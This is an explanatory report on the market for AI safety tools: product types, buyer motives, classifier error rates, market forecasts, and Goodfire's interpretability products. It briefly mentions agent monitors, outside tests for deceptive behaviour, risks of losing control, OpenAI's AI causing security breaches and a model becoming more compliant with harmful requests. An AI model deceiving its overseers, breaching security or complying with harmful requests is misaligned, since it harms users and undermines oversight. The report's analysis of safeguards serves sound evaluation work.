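# The commercial market for AI safety tools: what is sold, why customers buy it and how well it works

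## What is sold as AI safety tooling, and who buys it

AI safety tools are products and services that companies sell to find, reduce or document harm or failure in AI systems, or harm that people do with AI-made content. Some are software subscriptions that cost a few hundred dollars a month. Others are weeks of work by outside specialists, ending in a report. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, dates the earliest AI governance companies to about 2010 and describes a large increase in new ones in recent years. Buyers tend to come from industries that tested and documented risky products long before they used AI. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as key customers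 of Britain's specialised sellers.

This market has no agreed classification. The IAPP sorts vendors into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting, and leaves out companies that sell only one kind of test. The research firm Gartner (2026), which advises IT departments, divides "securing AI" into application security, usage control, governance platforms and gateways. *AI Safety* (2026), from the market-report seller New Market Pitch, lists Anthropic, which trains AI models, among the top safety startups. Zeltser (2026), a cybersecurity executive, complains in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* that vendors name products after ambitions rather than capabilities. In a catalogue of these products that Zeltser helps maintain, about a third of the claims about what a product covers concern jobs other than its central purpose. Sorting the products by what the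 customer receives is more useful.

### The product groups

Interpretability products help engineers work out what happens inside a model. The customer gets software or a research team's time, and sometimes a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect one property, such as whether an answer is made up. Goodfire is a typical seller. The team that trains or adapts the model usually pays, since the work needs access to its internals.

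A governance platform is software that lists an organisation's AI systems, maps them to rules and stores the evidence of compliance. Legal, risk or compliance departments buy it from companies such as Credo AI and OneTrust, and Gartner puts spending on these platforms at $275 million in 2026. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) looked at ten of them and found that they share a small set of parts: a register of AI systems, a risk assessment, automated model tests and a compliance check. In four of the ten, the compliance check is a separate questionnaire for each regulation.

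In an audit, people who are not responsible for an AI system check the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The customer receives a report and sometimes a certificate from the auditor or a certifying body stating that the system or organisation met the criteria. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the example of BSI, the British standards body, which customers pay to examine their algorithms, models and datasets and verify that a system performs as intended. The compliance department usually pays for an audit, though the sales department may push for one when a large client asks for proof.

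Detectors estimate whether AI made a given text, audio clip, image or video, or whether a set of accounts is acting together deceptively. The customer receives a score for each item. A typical vendor is Reality Defender, which sells detection of deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). The buyers are fraud departments at banks and the people at schools, newsrooms and social platforms who have to judge what users submit.

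Engineering departments are the main buyers of evaluation tools. An evaluation is any structured test of a model or of a product built on one. A benchmark is an evaluation that compares models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Braintrust, for instance, sells software that engineers use to run their own tests and compare scores between versions. Another language model, called an LLM judge, often grades the outputs.

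Guardrails check what goes into or comes out of a model and block or change some of it. The Agent Security Index, an online directory, lists 17 products under firewalls and guardrails, including Lakera Guard, now called Check Point AI Guardrails. Agent monitors are similar, but they review the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) and raise an alert or stop the agent. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit research group, is building monitors for agents that write code. Customers for guardrails and monitors receive running software and a stream of alerts, and their security departments pay.

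Outside testing of frontier models has the fewest customers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, hire specialists to look for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, usually before a release. Irregular, which works on AI and computer security, is a typical seller. The specialists produce a report for the developer's own safety team.

A single vendor may sell across several of these groups, and ownership changes quickly. Other companies have acquired more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser's catalogue, and Gartner expects large security companies to keep buying startups. An executive at the reseller Presidio told Alspach (*The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, 2026) that telling startups with lasting usefulness from those with a narrow feature is a growing priority.

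### Developers, deployers and two meanings of safety

A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses it in its own business or product. They can use different safety tools because they can see and change different things. A developer holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so it can study the model's internals, retrain it or hold back a release. A deployer that rents the model over the internet sends text and gets text back. It can do little more than rewrite the instructions, filter the traffic, restrict what the product does or change supplier. It can therefore use guardrails and run evaluations on its own tasks, but it mostly cannot use interpretability tools. A company that downloads an open model and adapts it is both a developer and a deployer.

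Good test results at the developer do not guarantee that an AI system will work well for the company that deploys it. Whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee depends on the bank's documents and instructions, which the developer has never seen. Under guidelines that Singapore's central bank issued in October 2026, financial institutions are accountable for the AI in their services even when a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). An auditor hired by the bank may also be unable to see how the system works, since companies often withhold information about their systems on grounds of commercial confidentiality, as the UK government notes.

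The word "safety" also causes confusion because it covers both the possibility that a very capable AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, and problems such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy. Researchers use it in both senses. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one section on assessing the risk of losing control and another on checking whether a system works as specified.

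*The case for AGI safety products*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, argues that some products can address both everyday and extreme failures. Engineers could apply a good interpretability method or a well-calibrated monitor, if one existed, to many kinds of both. Some ordinary precautions carry over too, because the access controls that stop a dishonest employee also limit a misaligned model. But the post concedes that in many ways the two sets of problems do not overlap, and that its whole case depends on whether lessons from today's products transfer to far more capable systems. It also warns that AI developers who buy safety evaluations may ask for capability tests and training environments, which pay better, and that a company that starts with safety can drift toward that work. For a deployer, a vendor's reputation in catastrophic risk is weak evidence that its product will catch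 an everyday error such as a wrong overdraft fee.

### Three reasons to buy the same test

Northmere Bank, an invented example, is about to launch a chatbot for its customers. The compliance firm Waystone says in *Consultation* (2026) that such chatbots can give inaccurate, harmful or inappropriate answers that lead to complaints, and can leak customer data, especially through third-party models. A vendor offers to test Northmere's chatbot. The vendor's staff will hold 2,000 conversations with it, some ordinary and some in which they pose as customers trying to trick it, then grade the answers and deliver a report with failure rates and transcripts.

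Northmere might buy because it wants to find failures before its customers do. This is demand for the result, meaning that the buyer wants failures found or prevented whether or not anyone else sees the report. A bank with this motive asks the vendor to concentrate on the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and waits for the report before fixing a launch date.

The bank might instead buy the test because a rule requires the work it does, which is mandated demand. Whether such a rule applies depends on where the bank is. Singapore's guidelines apply to all financial institutions and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They also cover generative AI and AI agents, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The draft called for evaluation and testing in proportion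 to the risk, according to *Singapore*, a note on the consultation by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The guidelines are a supervisor's expectations and let the bank choose its method, so they create demand for testing in general rather than for this vendor's test.

In the United States, the main guidance on models would place no such demand on Northmere. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Model Risk Management* (2026) with two other regulators in April. The guidance excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable standards. But supervisors' general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to the chatbot, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out.

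The third possibility is compliance signalling, where Northmere buys mainly to have a report, badge or certificate to show others, regardless of what it reveals about the system. Perhaps a corporate client has asked for evidence of testing, or the board wants a document on file. Northmere would launch the same chatbot on the same date whether the failure rate was 2% or 20%. Mandated demand can also turn into compliance signalling. If a rule requires testing and the bank buys a general certificate that involved no test of its chatbot, the rule prompted the purchase but the required testing has not been done.

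Buyers mix these motives, and the reason they give often fits more than one. DSIT found that most users of AI assurance, its term for this kind of checking, seek it to limit reputational risk, which could mean preventing an embarrassing failure or having a certificate to show after one. Fear of lawsuits is just as ambiguous, since a bank worried about them may want fewer bad answers or something to show a court. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which American lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021, when few such products existed, and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps.

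### The two ways a classifier can be wrong

Many of these products are classifiers, which sort items into two groups. Detectors, guardrails and probes all do this, as does an LLM judge that marks answers as pass or fail. A classifier can fail to flag an item that it should have flagged (a missed case) or flag a harmless one (a false positive).

Suppose Northmere's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, and 100 of them are attempts to extract another customer's data. The bank installs a guardrail that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages (its false positive rate). Because there are 9,900 harmless messages, the guardrail raises 198 false alarms a day alongside the 90 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. The share is this high because the base rate, the proportion of messages that are attacks, is only 1%. With ten attacks a day instead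 of 100, about 96% of the same guardrail's alerts would be false.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the software acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent customers, so a vendor's figure for missed cases means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly, can be misleading. Northmere's guardrail is right about 97.9% of the time, but a product that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

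### What to settle before seeing a vendor

The right place to start is deciding which failure the tool should address. *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Spring, Fallon and Metcalf, 2019) begins its list of questions for decision-makers with "What are you trying to find out?" "An unsafe chatbot" is too vague a problem to choose a tool for. A bank whose chatbot quotes wrong fees needs an evaluation against its own price list, while a data leak calls for access controls and perhaps a guardrail. Zeltser suggests also naming the asset that the product protects. Some products labelled "AI security" use AI to protect ordinary networks and do nothing for a chatbot.

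The buyer then needs a rough cost for that failure. If Northmere's chatbot handles 60,000 conversations a month and misquotes a fee in one of every 500, it makes 120 errors, which cost £4,200 a month to put right at £35 each. A tool that catches half of them saves £2,100 a month, so it isn't worth £3,000 a month if that is all it does. The cost of a serious data leak is harder to estimate. If the bank puts the chance at one in 50 each year and the loss at £5 million, the expected cost is £100,000 a year, and a tool that halved the risk would be worth up to £50,000 a year. These figures are guesses, but they help the bank judge whether a quotation is in the right range.

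Someone also has to act on what the tool finds. At two minutes per alert, the 198 daily false alarms in the guardrail example would take one employee 6.6 hours, most of a working day, not counting time spent on real attacks. A test before launch also needs someone in charge who has the authority to delay the launch. Fewer than a dozen products in Zeltser's catalogue help a customer respond to an AI incident or recover from one, and Zeltser advises giving that work to a named person rather than waiting for a product.

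Finally, the bank may have alternatives to buying the tool. It may already own something suitable, since established vendors keep adding AI features to products that their customers license. It may find free software, as 42 of the 102 tools in the Agent Security Index are open source. Staff could read 200 conversations a week, although at one error in 500 they would find a wrong fee only about once every two and a half weeks. Or the bank could have the chatbot answer every question about fees with text that a human wrote and approved. This would take a few days' work and might remove most of the problem.

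## Reading the figures for the size of the market

Forecasts of yearly spending on AI safety tools by 2030 range from about $1 billion to $276 billion. They differ mainly because the forecasters count different products and assume different rates of growth. Buyers often see these figures in sales presentations, where a large number can give the impression that everyone else is already buying. A market estimate cannot show whether a product works, but a good one helps a buyer judge how small the vendors are and how much they depend on investors. Both affect whether a product will still be on sale when the contract comes up for renewal.

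### A breakdown for 2026

In August 2026, Gartner published one of the more detailed breakdowns of the market for "securing AI", meaning software and platforms that help organisations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations. The percentages here are calculated from Gartner's dollar figures.

| Segment | 2026 spending ($ million) | Share of 2026 total | 2027 forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
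| AI application security | 508 | 18% | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 15% | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 10% | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 9% | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 48% | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 100% | 4,783 |

Usage control products manage which AI services employees use and what data they enter. A gateway is a checkpoint for a company's traffic to AI models. Almost half of the total is in "other", which Gartner does not define in its public summary. Gartner calls application security the largest category for 2027, although "other" is nearly three times as large. Interpretability, audits, deepfake detectors and outside tests of frontier models have no row. Some of them may be in "other", but the market is made up of software and platforms, so it probably excludes auditors' fees.

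These amounts are tiny compared with total spending on AI. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that total at $2.59 trillion for the year, of which securing AI is about 0.1% and governance platforms about 0.01%. The total is generous, though. *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast*, a Software Strategies Blog post by an industry analyst who follows the firm's paid research, reports that a July update raised the figure to $2.67 trillion and counts a chip both by itself and as part of the server that contains it. Infrastructure makes up 55% of the May total, and securing AI is still only 0.24% of the rest.

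Ratios like these are weak evidence that companies underspend on protection, though the analyst treats them as a sign of it. Nobody has established what the right ratio would be. Chips cost far more than software licences, and a bank whose own staff test its chatbot with free tools adds nothing to vendors' sales.

### Two estimates of governance spending

In February 2026, six months before the table above, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put spending on AI governance in 2026 at $492 million. The August figure for governance platforms in the same year is $275 million, or 44% less. Gartner has not said publicly that the two figures cover the same products, so the difference does not show that demand collapsed.

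The February announcement is inconsistent about what it measures. The headline refers to a market for governance platforms, the $492 million is "spending on AI governance", and the $1 billion that regulation will supposedly drive by 2030 is "total compliance spend". Gartner also described governance platforms in February as software that enforces policies and detects anomalies while an AI system runs. Usage control, application security and gateways perform many of those functions, and the August announcement listed them in separate rows. Products counted as governance in February may therefore have moved to another row by August, but this is a guess because neither announcement defines its scope.

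The growth rates are another reason to doubt that the two figures belong together. Spending would have to grow about 19% a year to rise from $492 million in 2026 to just over $1 billion in 2030. In the August table, spending on governance platforms grows by 77% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The two forecasts are therefore unlikely to cover the same set of products. Both show spending rising, and a claim that demand is falling would need two figures from the same series.

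### Two markets called "AI security"

The widest gaps between forecasts arise because "AI security" has two meanings. Software Strategies Blog's *$26B in identity deals closed in 2026* and a companion post sort six forecasts by what each one covers. Some count ordinary security products with AI built in, such as software that watches a company network for intruders, while others count products that protect AI systems. Gartner forecasts $204.5 billion for AI-enabled security products in 2030 and $16.4 billion for protecting AI. Most of the larger sum is not new spending, because companies already buy these products and vendors are adding AI to them. A guardrail vendor that quotes $204.5 billion as the size of its market overstates it about twelvefold.

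Gartner's figure of $51.3 billion for "AI cybersecurity" in 2026 combines the same two categories. Securing AI accounts for $2.8 billion of it, or between 5% and 6%. An earlier post on Software Strategies Blog gives this split for 2025, but the August table shows that the $2.8 billion is for 2026.

Forecasters who use the same phrase can also disagree. IDC, another research firm, puts spending on "securing AI" at $58.3 billion in 2027, about twelve times Gartner's $4.8 billion for the same phrase that year. IDC's figure appears without a definition on a page that invites companies to sponsor security conferences. It is 16% of the firm's forecast for all security spending. By Gartner's figures, protecting AI accounts for about 1% of security spending in 2026 and AI-enabled products for about 20%, so IDC's figure probably includes much of the spending on AI-enabled products.

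Forecasters can also agree by accident. Gartner and the report seller MarketsandMarkets both put their versions of the smaller market at about $3 billion in 2026, but MarketsandMarkets includes services and a wider range of governance and monitoring software, according to Software Strategies Blog. Dell'Oro Group, a third research firm, expects its version to grow from "virtually zero" to nearly $8 billion by 2030, according to ICT Business' *AI Security Market Forecast to Reach $8 Billion by 2030*. Gartner's figure for 2025 was already $1.5 billion.

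Even when forecasts define the market identically, different growth rates soon lead to very different totals. Gartner forecasts that the market for AI-enabled security products will grow by 43% a year, from $48.5 billion in 2026 to $204.5 billion in 2030. At the 25% a year that MarketsandMarkets assumes, the same market would reach $118 billion in 2030, which is $86 billion less.

### Britain's £1 billion

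The UK figures are closer to a measurement, though they are now two years old. In 2024 DSIT estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK and generating £1.01 billion. Only 84 were specialists, while 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance work in-house. The specialists, most of them small, generated £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. DSIT infers rapid growth because a 2023 government study found only 17 specialists. That study covered the whole AI sector, so DSIT's closer search for assurance firms may explain part of the increase.

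The £1.01 billion is gross value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. An auditor that charges £100,000 for a job and pays £30,000 to subcontractors has revenue of £100,000 but adds £70,000 of value. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, nonetheless describes the £1 billion as revenues.

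Revenue can be much larger than value added. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) reports revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion for the British AI sector as a whole in 2024. Revenue from AI assurance must also have been above its value added of £1.01 billion, but the wider sector's ratio of revenue to value added is a poor guide to how far above, since it fell from nearly three in 2022 to about two in 2024.

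No newer count seems to exist. In September 2025 the UK government repeated the 2024 numbers. In the same document it also gave a total of 161 British assurance firms, from the same research, without explaining why this differs from the 524. In June 2026 the trade body techUK still used the 2024 value in its announcement *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

The projections have changed more than the measurements. DSIT's 2024 report projects that the market will reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that DSIT hired for the estimate, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that this assumes growth at about the rate of the previous five years, or roughly 18% a year. Frontier thinks this growth is possible even if many of today's barriers remain. In the foreword to DSIT's report, however, the minister wrote that the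 market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken".

A year later the UK government nearly tripled the projection for 2035, to £18.8 billion, without any new measurement of the market. The new figure assumes that the country deals with barriers to AI adoption. Reaching it from the same starting point would take growth of about 30% a year.

### Where the $276 billion comes from

Figures lose their conditions and dates as people repeat them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026) that British AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, five years earlier than the government's date. They also quoted a projection of $276 billion for the global market by 2030.

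That second number comes from modelling by Juniper Ventures, an investment firm. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) explains what it covers. The definition includes technologies that do not exist yet or are at an early stage, such as monitoring mechanisms built into hardware and AI systems that do alignment research. The model starts from $1.6 billion in 2023, so spending would have to more than double every year for seven years. By 2030 it would equal 4.6% of the worldwide AI spending that Gartner expects. The definition is broader than Gartner's "securing AI", but a rise from about 0.1% to 4.6% in four years would still need a very good explanation.

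Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways then estimate Britain's revenue at almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030, assuming that it wins 8.5% of the global market, its share of cybersecurity in 2022. They admit that the return is hard to predict. Their £18 billion is close to the government's £18.8 billion, but it is revenue rather than value added, is for a different year and comes from a different method. The similarity may explain how the government's date of 2035 came to be given as 2030.

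### Funding and revenue

A company's revenue is what customers pay for its products, while its funding is what investors pay for a stake in it. Ten startups that sell security for AI agents had raised $3.6 billion by March 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. That is more than Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. Startups accumulate funding over several years, so the comparison reflects investors' hopes for future sales more than current sales.

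The prices of whole companies can mislead in a similar way. The blog's list of deals in security for AI agents includes Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, whose products control who and what can use sensitive accounts. Most of those users are not AI agents, and the analyst warns that Palo Alto Networks was not paying for agent security alone.

Some funding totals for "AI safety" exceed $100 billion because they include Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build a superintelligent AI safely. Both companies work on safety, but investors mainly fund them to develop powerful models. Combining their funding with that of companies that sell guardrails or audits therefore doesn't give a useful measure of investment in either business. New Market Pitch's list of top safety startups also includes Anthropic, so readers who use it to size the market could make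 the same mistake.

A second error is to record funding as sales. One automated company profile lists a $150 million funding round at Goodfire, the interpretability company, as its revenue. Revenue of that size would be more than half of the worldwide spending on governance platforms that Gartner expects in 2026. A buyer who believed the profile would think Goodfire had many paying customers and could survive without its investors.

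For a single vendor, it is more useful to ask how long its money will last. Suppose a company that wants to sell Northmere Bank a guardrail has $20 million left from its last funding round. It collects $3 million a year from customers and spends $13 million, so in two years it will need new investors or a company to buy it. The bank might still choose the product, but it would be wise to sign for one year rather than three and to secure the right to end the contract if another company buys the vendor.

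### Four checks on a market estimate

Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends* forecasts that the market it covers will reach $7.44 billion by 2030, a figure that a vendor might use in a presentation.

1. Definition. Ask for the list of products behind the number, and whether it includes services and hardware. MarketsandMarkets uses the same name for a market that runs from governance platforms to runtime protection. A company that sells only one of those cannot claim the whole amount as its market.

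2. Revenue or funding. "Market size" normally means a year's sales. If the number turns out to be investment, the value of companies or value added, it can't be compared with a forecast of spending.

3. Measured or forecast. Work back to the starting point. Grand View Research assumes growth of 21.6% a year from 2025, which implies sales of about $2.8 billion in that year. Ask how the firm arrived at the starting figure, then try a lower growth rate. At 10% a year, the market would reach $4.5 billion in 2030 instead of $7.44 billion.

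4. Who paid. Grand View charges between $4,950 and $7,950 for the report, and its customers probably include vendors who want a number to show investors. Gartner sells research to technology vendors as well as to the companies that buy from them. DSIT paid for the British estimate and wants the industry to grow, while an investment firm such as Juniper Ventures benefits when other investors take an interest. An estimate can be honest in all these cases, but each of these organisations has some reason to prefer a large market, so the buyer should give more weight to the starting figure than to the forecast.

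## Choosing and testing an interpretability product

Most AI safety tools judge a model by its input and output text. Interpretability products also use the activity inside the model, which is worth paying for only if it gives better or cheaper results than simpler methods. It sometimes does, but in the best-documented commercial case, a small model trained in the ordinary way caught at least as much as the interpretability product. A buyer should ask for a comparison with such a model before signing.

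### How the products work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Interpretability products start by running text through a model and recording some of these lists.

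Many products then break the activations into features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as phone numbers. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every number is zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature. In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, an automated pipeline wrote a readable label for each feature.

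To build a probe, engineers collect examples with and without one property, record the model's activations for both, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. A plain probe uses the raw activations, while an SAE probe uses the SAE's features. A finished probe adds little to running costs if the model is processing the text anyway.

Steering changes behaviour by raising or lowering a feature's activity while the model writes. Ember, Goodfire's first product, let customers do this over the internet from December 2024, according to Contrary Research. Users found that too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, explained why in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Models tend to represent the days of the week as a circle, so a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the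 middle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Goodfire now tries to follow the curve. Balsam still calls steering "cheating" as a solution, because it can prove that a feature causes a behaviour but doesn't offer a general way to fix it.

A more lasting fix is targeted training, which alters the model's weights. For example, engineers might use a probe's score as a reward, so that the model learns to produce answers that score well.

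Tracing works in the other direction, from a behaviour to the training examples behind it. Goodfire demonstrated this on Olmo 3, a model from the American research institute Ai2. Part of Olmo's training used preference data, pairs of responses with one marked as better. Ai2 said in September 2026 that this stage improved the model overall but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance, then tested changes to reduce it. The method also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that nobody would have thought to test for.

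Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes the training data, the training recipe and saved versions of the model from different stages. A company that adapts someone else's open model usually has only its own training data, so it can trace the effects of its own changes but not most of what the model learned earlier.

### What Goodfire sells

Silico, which followed Ember in April 2026, is a workspace where AI agents plan and run experiments on a customer's model. Goodfire aims it at teams that train or fine-tune models. According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download it for macOS, and companies can run a version on their own infrastructure or buy consulting.

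An individual subscription to Silico costs $1,000 a month and includes enough credit for five to ten automated experiments a week, or more if the customer supplies its own computers. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire makes little money at this price, though he hopes to lower it as the agents become more efficient. The podcast's host put the company's earlier deals with large customers at seven figures, and Balsam said Goodfire would keep sending its researchers to work with such customers. Individual subscribers therefore need their own staff who can tell a good experiment from a bad one. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer with confidential data should ask what those companies receive.

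Guide Labs, a smaller seller, trains language models with an architecture designed to be interpretable. Customers avoid having to decode a finished model, but they must switch to Guide Labs' model, so its quality on their own task matters as much as its explanations.

Goodfire's ownership is a practical concern for buyers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says that a $150 million funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $1.25 billion. Anthropic was an earlier investor. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had talked repeatedly with Goodfire while staff tried to understand security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused. The reported acquisition price was at least four times the February valuation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*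 announced that Goodfire is also one of four outside groups assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company.

A vendor's new owner might keep the technology for itself or stop supporting competitors' models. A customer should therefore get the right to keep running its probes and SAEs on its own servers after the contract ends, along with copies of the data and code used to produce them.

### Safety, science and model quality

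Goodfire describes model design and scientific discovery as the two main uses of its technology. Safety is only part of model design, and a result in one area is weak evidence of how well the technology works in another.

In the best-known scientific project, Goodfire studied a model from the company Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease. The model based its predictions on the length of DNA fragments found outside cells, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire calls this a new class of biomarkers. The explanation is valuable in itself because it gives researchers a hypothesis to test in other patients. A bank, by contrast, benefits from an explanation of its chatbot only if the explanation leads to fewer errors. The two uses overlap when an explanation reveals that a model relies on a quirk of how the data was collected, which would be a safety finding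 in medicine.

Other results that Goodfire advertises concern quality or cost. One method stops a model's written reasoning once a probe indicates that the model has settled on an answer, which saves up to 68% of tokens. Another produced about 30% more viable candidates from a materials-design model. Buyers may have good reasons to pay for these, but such purchases are not safety spending. Reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) counts as both a safety and a quality improvement.

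### The 58% cut in hallucinations

Goodfire claims to have cut a language model's hallucinations by 58%, at about one-ninetieth of the cost of an LLM judge. Both figures come from an experiment by its own researchers, reported in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers started with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that need long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. They used these labels to train one probe that finds claims and another that estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

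Retraining alone reduced Gemma's false claims by only 10%. Inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing made the text that followed more accurate, which added 35 percentage points to the reduction, and the corrections themselves added another 13, for a total of 58%. That total also depended on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and choosing the best. With the monitor and inserted corrections but no retraining, the original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims. A buyer that wants a better model without running a monitor all the time can therefore expect a reduction closer to 10%.

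The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of its alerts were correct. The system then corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. At these rates, it would catch 560 of 1,000 false claims and correct or retract about 325.

Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so the experiment could miss mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk. Goodfire promises "no degradation in standard benchmarks" on its website, but Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Scores on the other nine benchmarks rose or stayed within half a point of the original.

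The cost claim compares $3,818 for scoring responses with the probes against an estimated $344,064 for scoring them with Gemini and web searches. It leaves out the cost of labelling the data and developing the probes, and a large model that searches the web is an expensive alternative. The comparison with a cheap judge is more informative. In that test, Gemma graded its own responses from 1 to 10. With 256 responses to choose from, those selected by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected by Gemma's grades. This is good evidence that the activations contained information that Gemma's grades did not reflect.

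### Rakuten's guardrail and the case for simpler methods

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before they reached outside model providers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* gives an unusually open account of the work. Goodfire trained its classifiers on artificial messages in English and Japanese because of privacy concerns, then tested them on real messages. It ran Llama 3.1 8B as a "sidecar", a small model that reads the same messages as the main model, and attached the probes to it.

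The SAE probes found more personal data in real messages than the plain probes did, and they cost 10 to 500 times less than LLM judges with similar performance. (Goodfire's page for customers, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives 15 to 500.) GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, the judges at the two ends of the range, are now more than a year old, so buyers should repeat the comparison with current models and prices.

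Goodfire also tested a version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task. DeBERTa found as many items as the SAE probes when it had to mark each item's exact boundaries, and more when marking half of an item was enough. The cost comparison covers only LLM judges, but DeBERTa would probably have been cheaper to run than Llama. Rakuten still chose the SAE probes.

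Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases. It argues that a customer can add new probes to the same sidecar at almost no extra running cost, while a fine-tuned model needs retraining or a second model beside it. This is a strong argument if a company wants to detect 20 properties, but not if it wants to detect one. The argument also applies to plain probes, which any competent machine-learning engineer can train without buying an SAE.

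Researchers at Google DeepMind had already found reasons to doubt that SAEs were worth the extra work. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' messages. Plain probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of message absent from the training data, where SAE probes did clearly worse. The team gave SAE research a lower priority and later that year adopted what it calls "pragmatic interpretability", which means starting from a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and giving up full reverse engineering of models as the immediate goal.

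Goodfire was surprised that its results differed. It suggests as possible reasons that the shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies, that its SAE was smaller relative to the model, and that its task involved labelling single tokens and a language that Llama handles poorly. Plain probes still did better on English-only data. SAEs may therefore help when training data is unlike real use, but a buyer can't assume so. The dispute is over SAEs, not probes in general. Balsam says nearly every frontier developer uses probe-based guardrails, with OpenAI as a possible exception.

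### The argument over "clean" networks

Researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, engineers need a second network, such as an SAE, to separate the concepts.

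In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find the original examples, now thinks that neurons mostly combine related things. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responded to a V shape common to both. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main function. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on the thresholds chosen.

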